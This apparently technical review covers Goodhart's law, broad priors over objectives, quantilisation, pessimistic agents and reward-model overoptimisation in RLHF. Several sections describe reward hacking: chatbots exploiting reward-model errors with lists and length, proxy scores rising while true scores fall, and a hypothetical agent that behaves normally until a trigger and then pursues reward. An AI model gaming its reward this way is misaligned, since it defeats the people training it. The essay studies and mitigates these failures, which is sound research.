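If the 100 functions really are equally likely to be true, choosing the unfamiliar plan is not a mistake, because a 74% chance of being worth 1 is better than a certain 0.7. Armstrong makes this case in *When Goodharting Is Optimal* with the example of a robot that gets a reward for each turn it spends on the correct square. The robot gives the left square a 50.1% chance of being correct and the right square 49.9%, and it can't learn more. It should go left and stay there, because moving back and forth would waste turns on the square in between. Someone who wanted the robot on the right would have agreed to this policy in advance, if they had known only that their square was equally likely to be given the 50.1% or the 49.9%.

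*AISC team report*, from a 2023 research programme, generalises the argument. It studies agents that know how the errors in their measure are distributed and so can correct for regressional Goodhart. In one example, actions with extremely high scores are worth little on average, because those scores mostly come from large errors. The Bayesian agent prefers actions with more moderate scores, and on average its choices turn out as well as it expected.

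Maximising the average is safe only if the agent's probabilities are right. If they are only estimates, the average is itself an imperfect measure, and maximising it selects for errors in the estimates. The report calls this a second-level Goodhart's law. It expresses hope that the Bayesian correction still reduces the damage, but doesn't expect further layers of uncertainty about the probabilities to help.

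Armstrong also lists conditions under which we needn't worry much about maximising the average. The one he thinks is hardest to ensure is that the prior contains the ideal function and doesn't penalise it. A universal prior contains the ideal function if that function is computable, but penalises it for every bit of its length. If human values are complicated, someone who held them would not have accepted the odds in advance, because they would have known that their function was likely to get less weight than simpler ones.

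### Steep losses

Armstrong's main reply to Demski is that the one-half threshold applies only if true utility rises roughly in proportion to resources. Suppose the balcony robot can give a share $s$ of the space to real plants and the rest to plastic ones. The true function has a weight of 0.4, and the other functions are worth $1-s$. If true utility equals $s$, the robot gives the real plants no space. But if the first few plants matter most, so that true utility is $\sqrt s$, the robot maximises

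$$0.4\sqrt{s}+0.6\,(1-s)$$

It gives a ninth of the balcony to real plants, and the owner gets a third of the possible utility. This protection is weaker for a less probable function. If the function's weight were 1%, the owner would get only about half a percent of the possible utility.

*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* gives a stronger version. Armstrong imagines an agent that knows five things people care about, and knows that they also care about 100 of another 1,000 things, but not which 100. An agent that maximises only the five known things ignores the rest. If it instead maximises the average of all 105, it still neglects anything that takes a lot of resources to provide.

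Armstrong then defines utility as the lowest level among the 105 things people care about, so that losing any one of them is a disaster. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 things take a lot of resources to maintain. The chance that people care about none of these 40 is about 1.4%, so the agent looks after all 1,005.

This is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and it behaves cautiously because the designers told it that value is fragile. They also gave it the full list of 1,005 things. A universal prior contains functions under which value is fragile, but also functions under which nothing is fragile, and these may well be shorter. The designers would have to build in the fragility, which means narrowing the prior.

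Demski mentions another rule, under which the agent raises each utility to the power of its weight and multiplies the results instead of adding them. If true utility equals $s$, the robot then maximises $s^{0.4}(1-s)^{0.6}$ and gives real plants 40% of the balcony, the same as the weight on true utility. The agent also avoids leaving any function with zero utility if it can. But a universal prior includes the function that equals 0 whatever happens. Any positive weight on that function makes every product zero, so the agent can't rank its plans.

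### Utility functions have no common scale

An average also requires all the functions to use the same units. As *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains, the standard theory of utility leaves the unit arbitrary. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten wouldn't change any of her choices, but it would change the average of her utilities and Bob's. So it makes no sense to say that she prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as he prefers beer to vodka until someone chooses a common scale.

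The choice of how to scale the utility functions can decide what the agent does. Suppose an agent has ten plans and two equally probable utility functions. Under function A, one plan is worth 1 and the other nine are worth 0. Under function B, five plans are worth 1 and the other five, including the best plan under A, are worth 0. The designers could scale the two functions to have the same range, the same difference between the best plan's value and the average value (the max-mean method from *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*), or the same variance.

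| What the designers equalise | Best minus worst, A | Best minus worst, B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Best minus average | 1.11 | 2 | One of B's five plans |
| Variance | 3.33 | 2 | A's plan |

*Statistical normalization methods* argues that equalising variance is the most plausible way to give every function equal influence. Armstrong worked on the same problem with the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, and reports in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that they found no clearly best method. He adds that unless one function alone determines the result, the agent's choice can depend on irrelevant alternatives, meaning options it wouldn't choose anyway.

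Rescaling can also remove the protection that steep losses provide. Suppose the true function has a weight of 0.1 and assigns 0.8 to the real plants but −10 to a balcony without living plants. Switching to plastic then lowers the average by 0.1 × 10.8 = 1.08 through the true function and raises it by 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 through the others, so the robot keeps the real plants. If the designers rescale the true function's range from −10 to 1 to 0 to 1, the real plants are worth 0.98 and the loss lowers the average by only 0.098, so the robot chooses plastic.

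Without rescaling, the agent puts most of its effort into whichever functions produce large numbers easily. Armstrong considers rescaling a clear solution to that problem, even though every standard method introduces small distortions.

A very broad prior makes rescaling harder. To calculate a mean or a variance over all possible histories, the designers must also choose a probability for each history. Equalising the range requires knowing the highest value that each program ever returns, and no general method can find that. Requiring every program to return a number between 0 and 1 doesn't create a common scale either. If the prior contains a function $U$, it also contains $U/1000$, which ranks outcomes in the same way but has a thousandth of the influence. The influence of a set of preferences therefore depends partly on how many bits it takes to write each scaled copy.

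### Utilities without a limit

If the programs can return numbers of any size, the average may not exist. de Blanc proves a result of this kind for an agent that knows its utility function but not its environment. His assumptions are:

- The agent gives positive probability to every computable environment, and a program can calculate a lower limit on each of these probabilities from the environment's description.
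- Utility depends on the agent's whole infinite sequence of perceptions.
- Utility is "computably unbounded", which means that for any number, a program can find a finite run of perceptions that guarantees a higher utility.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is computably unbounded in both directions, expected utility is always undefined.

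This is because short programs can describe enormous numbers. Suppose it takes 60 extra bits to describe an environment that will eventually provide a utility of $2^{2^{100}}$. Those bits divide the environment's weight by $2^{60}$, but its contribution to the average is still about $2^{2^{100}-60}$. De Blanc constructs an infinite sequence of environments whose utilities grow so fast that infinitely many of them contribute at least 1, and the sum therefore doesn't converge. All of these environments match everything the agent has seen so far, so more evidence of the same kind doesn't help.

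A universal prior over utility functions causes similar trouble even if the agent knows exactly what each action will do. The prior would include a function under which a cup of coffee is worth $2^{2^{100}}$, another under which it is worth minus that amount, and others with even larger values.

De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid this problem. Utility could depend on something other than perceptions, though the average might still fail to exist. Utility could also be uncomputable. For example, if the utility of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, utility has no upper limit but its expected value is finite. The agent could consider fewer environments, which would make its prior less broad. The simplest solution is to bound utility, which guarantees that the average exists.

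### Planning for the worst case

An agent could instead choose the plan with the best worst-case value across all hypotheses. The balcony robot would then keep the real plants, because they are worth at least 0.4 under every function, while plastic plants are worth 0 under the true one. But a universal prior includes a function that assigns 0 to every outcome, so every plan has a worst case of 0. To use this rule, the agent therefore has to consider only a set of plausible hypotheses.

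Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that does this with models of the world that also predict its rewards. The agent ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of the total, such as 95%. It scores each policy by its expected reward under whichever of these models is worst for that policy, then follows the policy with the highest score. Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor who can choose actions for it. It tends to defer to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than the agent's own worst-case estimate, and it always defers when that estimate is zero.

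Their main safety result covers any event $E$ that has never happened and that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true model $\mu$. The proof uses another model, $\mu_E$, which matches $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever, so no observation before $E$ can distinguish the two. The constant $c_E$ is the weight of $\mu_E$ relative to that of $\mu$. As long as $\mu_E$ stays in the plausible set, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks its mentor. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior trapped AIXI with a similar hypothesis, which here serves as a safeguard.

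With a broad prior, the guarantee requires extreme pessimism. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$ and describing $E$ takes 20 more bits. For a 99% guarantee, $1-\beta$ must be below about $10^{-38}$, so the agent has to do well under almost every model it hasn't ruled out. Its worst-case estimate will often be zero, and the mentor will choose most of the actions.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone at first, so that the true model starts with far more weight. If that raised its weight to one half, $1-\beta$ would only have to be below about 5 in a billion. But the mentor's demonstrations can't raise the true model's weight relative to models that predict the same observations.

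They also prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that it asks for help less and less often, but they give no limit on how long this takes. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. The main drawback is that the theorem covers good unprecedented events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave the first cure for a disease to the mentor.

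In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong objects that a worst-case rule ignores how likely each hypothesis is. Suppose people need one of a trillion trillion things, and nobody knows which. A worst-case agent wouldn't put any of them at risk, whatever it could gain. If one of them had already gone wrong, the agent would give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of repairing it. He argues that any good reason for caution is also information the designers could include in the average.

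A reader answered with the example of an opponent who hides landmines where they will do the most harm. A driver who can't predict the opponent has to plan against the worst placement. A very broad prior might create such opponents if some of its hypotheses contain scheming agents.

### Quantilisation

An agent can also limit how hard it optimises. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a method by Jessica Taylor called quantilisation. The agent starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. With $q=0.1$, it picks from the best tenth of what a person might do.

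No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution $D$. If $Q$ is the agent's distribution and $c(a)\ge0$ is the hidden cost of action $a$, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

If a person would cause a disaster one time in a million, an agent with $q=0.1$ causes it at most one time in 100,000. This bound holds no matter how badly the agent's utilities reflect what people want, so a broad prior over objectives can't weaken it.

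A broad prior can make the method less useful, though. If the remaining functions disagree so much that their average barely differs between actions, the top tenth of actions is hardly better than the rest. Ryan Carey points out in *when to use quantilization* that if utilities are completely flat, an agent gains nothing by departing from imitation.

The limit also weakens when the agent makes many decisions separately. A person who takes a certain kind of action 10% of the time would almost never take it 20 times in a row, but a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ could take it every time.

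*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilisation gives the best possible guarantee when hidden effects can be very harmful but only slightly beneficial. If they can be extremely good or extremely bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. For example, a person might take one action with a large hidden benefit and another with an equally large hidden harm. Their behaviour would look harmless on average, but a quantiliser might pick only the second action.

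Carey also trained quantilisers on human play in three simple games with misleading scores. The quantilisers earned more true reward than pure optimisers in all three games. They clearly beat imitation only in the hopping-robot game, with $q=0.01$. In the other two, they did somewhat worse.

### When the trusted distribution is also learned

Nobody can write down how likely a person is to take each possible action, so the agent would have to learn that distribution too. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study what happens if the agent learns it using a universal prior. They analyse a method similar to quantilisation, in which an agent maximises reward but must stay close to a model that imitates a trusted person. They measure the agent's distance from this model by how much evidence an observer would expect to get that the agent, and not the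 imitator, was choosing the actions.

A universal prior over the person's behaviour includes hypotheses such as "acts normally until the first snowfall, then does whatever maximises reward". Until it snows, this hypothesis fits the person's behaviour as well as the truth does. If the extra clause takes 50 bits, the imitator gives such hypotheses at least a $2^{-50}$ share of its weight. An agent that waits for snow and then pursues reward without restraint is therefore at most about 50 bits away from the imitator over its whole lifetime, even if the real person would never do this. A quantiliser with $q=0.1$ that chose its whole policy at once would still be very unlikely to pick this policy. If it chose each action separately, it could raise the probability of an action by a factor of 10 at each decision, so its limit would allow this behaviour after 16 decisions, since $10^{16}$ is more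 than $2^{50}$.

More demonstrations hardly help, because simple events keep happening for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They also trained an agent to stay close to the language model Mixtral-8x7B and found that it exploited the probability that the model still gave to simple behaviour, with bad but not catastrophic results.

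They propose replacing the imitator with one that asks for help when its hypotheses about the person disagree. In theory this avoids the problem, but like exact Bayesian imitation it takes too much computation to run, and they had no way to test an approximation. A broader prior would also give such an imitator more disagreements to ask about.

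## How well do Gaussian processes and neural reward models stand in for a broad prior?

No computer can run an agent with an exact universal prior, so engineers who want a flexible prior over objectives use a computable substitute. One option is a Gaussian process, a broad prior over smooth functions with a formula for its uncertainty. The other is a neural reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to score outcomes. Companies use these models to train chatbots.

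### A Gaussian process over rewards

Under a Gaussian process prior, the rewards of any finite set of outcomes follow a joint normal distribution. The designers describe each outcome by a list of numerical features $x$. They also choose a kernel, a function that gives the correlation between the rewards of two outcomes before any feedback arrives. A simple kernel from Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, is

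$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\lVert x-x'\rVert^2\right)$$

where $\kappa$ controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance.

Suppose the drinks robot describes coffee only by its strength and uses $\kappa=1$. Before any feedback, its estimate of every coffee's value is 0 with a standard deviation of 1. It then learns for certain that a coffee of strength 4 is worth 1. For any other coffee, the new mean is $k$ and the new variance is $1-k^2$, where $k$ is the kernel's value for that coffee and the strength-4 coffee.

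| Strength | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The mean is the robot's best guess, and the standard deviation measures its remaining uncertainty. At strength 7, the robot has learned almost nothing, so the standard deviation is still nearly as large as it was at the start.

People rarely report rewards as numbers, so Chu and Ghahramani's method learns from comparisons. The observation model adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the reward of each option, so a person prefers $v$ to $u$ with probability

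$$\Phi\left(\frac{f(v)-f(u)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $f$ is the reward function and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\sigma=0.5$ and $v$ is worth 1 more than $u$, the person picks $v$ 92% of the time.

With this observation model, the posterior is no longer exactly normal. The usual remedy is the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable set of rewards and fits a normal distribution centered there with the same curvature. The search is easy because the posterior has a single peak. When the robot predicts a new comparison, it adds its own uncertainty about the rewards to the person's noise. If its mean rewards for the two options differ by 1 and the variance of the difference is 2, it predicts $v$ with a probability of 74%, compared with 92% if it were certain of the rewards.

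The calculation requires solving equations with an $n\times n$ matrix, where $n$ is the number of distinct outcomes in the comparisons. The time this takes grows in proportion to $n^3$, so ten times as many outcomes take a thousand times as long.

### Learning from a few answers

In small problems, Gaussian processes can learn a complicated reward from very little feedback. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) had ten people teach a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person privately assigned scores to eight targets and then compared pairs of shots. The robot wasn't given the targets' locations and could vary only the speed and angle of its shots.

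A reward that is a weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest at a corner of the robot's range, so it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle, whereas a Gaussian process can. Bıyık and colleagues also had the robot choose informative questions, meaning ones it expected the person to find easy but whose answers it couldn't predict. After 15 questions with each method, they tested its predictions and had the person rate its top-ranked shot from 1 to 9.

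| Reward model | Questions | Correct predictions | Rating of best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Chosen by the robot | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum | Chosen by the robot | 62% | 3.4 |

The predictions covered only five test questions per person, so the percentages are rough, but the ratings clearly favour the flexible model.

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, learned rewards from behaviour instead. In one experiment, a simulated expert moved around a 32-by-32 grid of coloured objects. The reward was positive on squares near objects of both colour 1 and colour 2, negative on squares near only colour 1, and zero elsewhere. No weighted sum of distances can express this rule. Given at least 16 example paths of eight steps each, the Gaussian process learned rewards that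 produced behaviour as good as that produced by the true reward, including on new grids.

However, this method keeps only the most probable reward function and discards the uncertainty, so it doesn't help an agent that needs to know when to ask. Both experiments also relied on people to choose the features. Bıyık and colleagues note that a robot's entire trajectory often has too many dimensions to be a realistic input.

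Later work has made the observation model more realistic. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers models of people who can't tell similar options apart and people with several conflicting utilities.

### The price of breadth

The number of dimensions matters because a smooth function can vary independently in many different regions. The statistician Charles Stone worked out the best possible rate of learning in the early 1980s. For functions of smoothness $b$ (roughly, the number of times one can differentiate them) in $d$ dimensions, the error after $n$ noisy observations shrinks like $n^{-b/(2b+d)}$. Constants aside, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about

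$$n\approx\varepsilon^{-(2+d/b)}$$

observations. With $b=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is a thousand observations in two dimensions and ten million in ten. With 50 features it is $10^{27}$. These observations are noisy readings of the reward itself, and a comparison usually carries less information.

A Gaussian process over ten million distinct outcomes would need a matrix with $10^{14}$ entries, or about 800 terabytes. Levine and colleagues avoid such a large matrix by computing the reward from its values at a small set of "inducing points". If the reward has only two constant regions, two well-placed points are enough. But nobody knows in advance how many points a complicated reward needs, and using too few excludes some reward functions from the prior.

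Stone's rate describes the hardest functions in the class, so a particular reward may be much easier to learn. If only two of ten features matter and fitting the kernel can identify them, the number of observations needed may be closer to that of the two-dimensional problem. Greater smoothness also reduces the number needed, and with $b=10$, a thousand observations are enough even in ten dimensions. In each case, fewer observations are needed because an assumption rules out most of the alternatives or makes them unlikely.

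A universal prior is broad in a different way. How much feedback a learner needs with it depends on the length of the program for the true reward, not directly on the number of dimensions. "Good if the first and tenth features are equal" is a short program, so a learner with a universal prior could pick it up quickly even though its value jumps. The Gaussian kernel favours smooth functions and has no special preference for functions with short descriptions.

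### Uncertainty depends on the kernel

The coffee robot was uncertain about a strength of 7 because the kernel treated 7 as far from 4. With $\kappa=0.01$ instead of 1, the same calculation gives a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.29. The robot would then be fairly sure that a much stronger coffee is almost as good, although it has the same evidence.

Designers often choose the $\kappa$ that best explains the feedback. This is sensible for familiar outcomes, but the reward may change much faster elsewhere. Levine and colleagues point out that the standard kernel has difficulty with rewards that are flat over wide regions and vary rapidly in others. They add a kernel that stretches some regions and compresses others. They learn the locations from the data, which they can't do for a region that nobody has visited.

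Features cause a similar problem. If the balcony robot describes plants by colour and shape, a convincing plastic plant has the same features as a healthy real one. The distance between them is zero, so the robot is equally confident about both. Adding "alive" as a feature may not be enough. Levine and colleagues learn a separate weight for each feature and penalise using many features. Such a method might keep "green" and drop "alive", since either one explains the owner's ratings so far.

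Even when the model's uncertainty is right, its best guess for an unfamiliar outcome can depend on an arbitrary choice. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward, so Bıyık and colleagues set the reward of one arbitrary reference trajectory to 0. A trajectory far from all the others then has an expected reward of 0 too. If the reference is an excellent shot, unfamiliar shots will look excellent until the robot learns more. An agent that maximises only the mean might therefore prefer them to familiar ones, and it would need to take the variance into account to be cautious.

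### The prior inside a neural network

A neural reward model usually starts as a language model. Engineers replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, then train the model on comparisons between answers. Training finds the scores that best predict people's choices, on the assumption that people are noisily rational. The network's structure, initial weights and training method make it much more likely to learn some functions than others, even though nobody writes down a prior.

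Chris Mingard and colleagues studied this implicit prior in small networks. With seven yes-or-no inputs, there are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of inputs. Almost all of these functions look patternless, but networks with random weights produce simple functions far more often than a random choice among all functions would. In *Deep neural networks have an inherent Occam's razor* (2025), they varied the strength of this preference by changing the initial weights. Combining the resulting prior with the data accurately predicted which functions trained networks learned. An earlier paper, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), found that ordinary training produces functions with roughly the probabilities that Bayesian updating would give them.

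These results suggest that a neural network resembles a universal prior more than a Gaussian process with a standard kernel does. But they come from much smaller problems than scoring a conversation. A preference for simple functions can also be harmful when a simple function fits the feedback for the wrong reason, such as "longer answers are better" in chatbot training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length when they extrapolated. The paper studied methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, so the problem can arise without a separate reward model.

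A reward model also inherits what its language model has already learned. It needs only a small change to reward a concept that the language model represents clearly, but a lot of feedback to reward one that the language model barely represents. Pretraining therefore favors some objectives over others, much as the choice of programming language does in a universal prior.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models of each size that differed only in the random seed, which affects the initial weights and the sample of text. For each task, they made five reward models from each pretrained model, for a total of 25 per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on comparisons of chatbot answers averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward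 models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

### Estimating a network's uncertainty

A single network gives one score with no indication of how reliable it is. Engineers have several ways to estimate its uncertainty.

The most common way to get uncertainty estimates from neural reward models is to train several separately, as an ensemble. The average of their predictions serves as the reward estimate, and the spread serves as the uncertainty. Dropout, a version that takes less compute, runs one network many times with random parts of it switched off.

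Bayesian reward models, as *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes them, keep a posterior over the network's weights. Since a large network has billions of weights, a common shortcut keeps a posterior only over those of the last layer. The rest of the network turns each answer into a list of features $z$, and the score is a weighted sum $\theta\cdot z$. With a normal prior on $\theta$ and the Laplace approximation, the uncertainty is

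$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$$

where the matrix $H$ records which directions in feature space the comparisons have covered. *RewardUQ* (2026) uses a simplified form in which $H$ is the prior's contribution, $\lambda I$, plus the sum of $(z-z')(z-z')^\top$ over all compared pairs.

For example, suppose there are two features, $\lambda=1$, and the agent has seen 100 comparisons between answers that differed by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. The uncertainty is then $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, for an answer with features (1, 0), but still 1 for an answer with features (0, 1). This last-layer method is a Gaussian process whose kernel comes from the language model, so it has the same weakness. If the network gives living and plastic plants the same features, the method assigns no uncertainty to the difference between their rewards.

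*RewardUQ* compares a last-layer method, dropout and two kinds of ensemble, using language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The last-layer method did best in most settings but fell behind an ensemble on one of the three training sets. The starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing improvements, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence. Its tests used fixed sets of comparisons, so they don't show how reliable the estimates are when a chatbot searches for answers with high scores.

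### What happens when a policy optimises the score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured that effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its "gold" scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

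They optimised the chatbot either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best-scoring of $n$ answers (best-of-$n$). They measured its distance from its starting point by the KL divergence, which for best-of-$n$ is about $\log n-(n-1)/n$. This is about 5.9 nats for $n=1{,}000$ and about 10 for $n=60{,}000$.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

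where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, the gold score under best-of-$n$ rises to 1.25 at $d=2.5$, then falls back to zero at $d=5$. The reward model's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted those for up to 60,000.

The decline matters because random error alone wouldn't cause it. If the reward model's score were the true reward plus independent normal noise with the same variance as the true reward, each extra point of score would bring half a point of true reward on average. Optimisation would then raise the true reward by less than the score, but would not lower it on average. Since the gold score fell, the reward model must have had some other kind of error, which correcting for random noise alone would not fix.

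Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original chatbot. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited the damage but didn't increase the gold score at a given distance from the original.

### Do the members of an ensemble make the same mistakes?

An ensemble of reward models should help if its members' errors are independent. Suppose each of five models wrongly gives a high score to 10% of bad answers. With independent errors, all five would give a high score to only one bad answer in 100,000, so a search through 10,000 bad answers would probably find none. But if the models also share a flaw that affects one bad answer in 1,000, the same search would find about ten that all five score highly, and the models' agreement would make those scores look reliable.

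Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reported very good results with five-member ensembles. They used a setup like Gao and colleagues', with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They compared using the members' average score, their lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among members.

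For best-of-$n$ with up to 12,500 answers, using the lowest score or the penalty stopped the gold score from declining. The final score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher with flipped labels. With the plain average, the gold score still declined when labels were flipped. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger to prevent the decline, which reduced performance a lot.

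Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and got less encouraging results. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the best-of-$n$ summaries chosen by a single reward model above the original system's summaries 85.3% of the time. Ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately raised it to 90%.

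But all the members rewarded some of the same bad habits. After a chatbot was trained for helpfulness against an ensemble, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons, where people had shown no preference for lists. Models trained to write high-quality summaries came to write ones twice as long, and those trained for factual accuracy came to write shorter ones that left out numbers. The ensemble whose members were pretrained separately had these problems too.

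Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles detect uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but tend to underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may make the same extrapolation error. They suggest methods that measure how far an answer is from the training comparisons, such as Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian processes. I think this is a good direction, but it works only if the features place an answer padded with lists far from an ordinary one.

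Ensembles that save compute by sharing one network may have even less variety, because their output layers can't differ about something the shared network doesn't represent. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three output layers did about as well as three separate networks in a test with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that also adapted the inner layers resisted over-optimisation better than those that varied only the output layer.

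### Using the uncertainty

Even a good estimate of uncertainty helps only if the agent uses it properly. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that one natural Bayesian method makes uncertain answers more attractive. It treats "this answer is optimal" as an event with probability $e^{r/\beta}$, where the highest possible reward is 0, and averages that probability over the uncertain reward. The answer's effective reward is then

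$$\tilde r=\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]\ge\mathbb{E}[r]$$

Suppose $\beta=0.1$, one answer is certainly worth −0.3, and another is equally likely to be worth 0 or −1, for an average of −0.5. The second answer's effective reward is about −0.07, so the method chooses it. Ordinary expected utility would choose the first answer, and a worst-case rule would do so by a wider margin.

Most recent methods penalize answers whose reward is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when either the reward model or the human labels are unreliable. In small grid worlds, this led to 93.6% fewer incidents of the agent exploiting the score, and the agent committed almost no safety violations with up to 30% label noise. However, there are far fewer opportunities for unexpected errors in a grid world than in open-ended conversation.

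*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bayesian reward model for language models that builds each reward from a few non-negative factors, to discourage it from relying on accidental signs of quality such as length and style. The paper reports much less over-optimisation and better results on unfamiliar data. This approach addresses ensemble members' shared errors more directly than adding members does. It does so by assuming that a few factors explain what people like, which makes the prior more specific and could suppress something that people care about but rarely mention.

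### Do more data and larger models help?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Above that number, more comparisons and larger reward models both raised the best gold score. Larger chatbots gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more than smaller ones.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how quickly more comparisons help. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the original chatbot, no method can improve the average true reward by more than

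$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. If $p=0.01$ and $K$ is large, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most $4.2\sigma$. A hundred times as many raise the limit only to $5.2\sigma$. Doubling the original limit would take about $6\times10^{16}$ comparisons.

The formula also implies that the allowed divergence $K$, which limits how hard the chatbot is optimised, should grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it grows faster, the chatbot starts to exploit errors in the reward model, and if it grows more slowly, the chatbot misses some of the possible improvement.

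Like the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, this one unrealistically assumes that rewards are independent, so Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with language models. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ could reach on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each.

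The peak rose with the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest model, this relationship explained 99% of the variation between data sizes, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$. A formula using $\log M$ itself fitted that model almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. The results may also be somewhat optimistic, because Aouad and colleagues used gold scores to find each peak, and someone training a real chatbot has no gold scores to show when to stop.

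Size alone doesn't remove the errors that reward models share. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining still scored each other's top-rated answers differently at every size up to 3 billion. These models are small by 2026 standards, but Aouad and colleagues found the same slow improvement with data in models of up to 4 billion parameters. More comparisons of ordinary answers would also do little to correct the chatbot's habit of making lists, since ordinary answers rarely contained them. Comparisons of answers the chatbot produces after training would be more useful, because they would cover the cases where the reward model is wrong.
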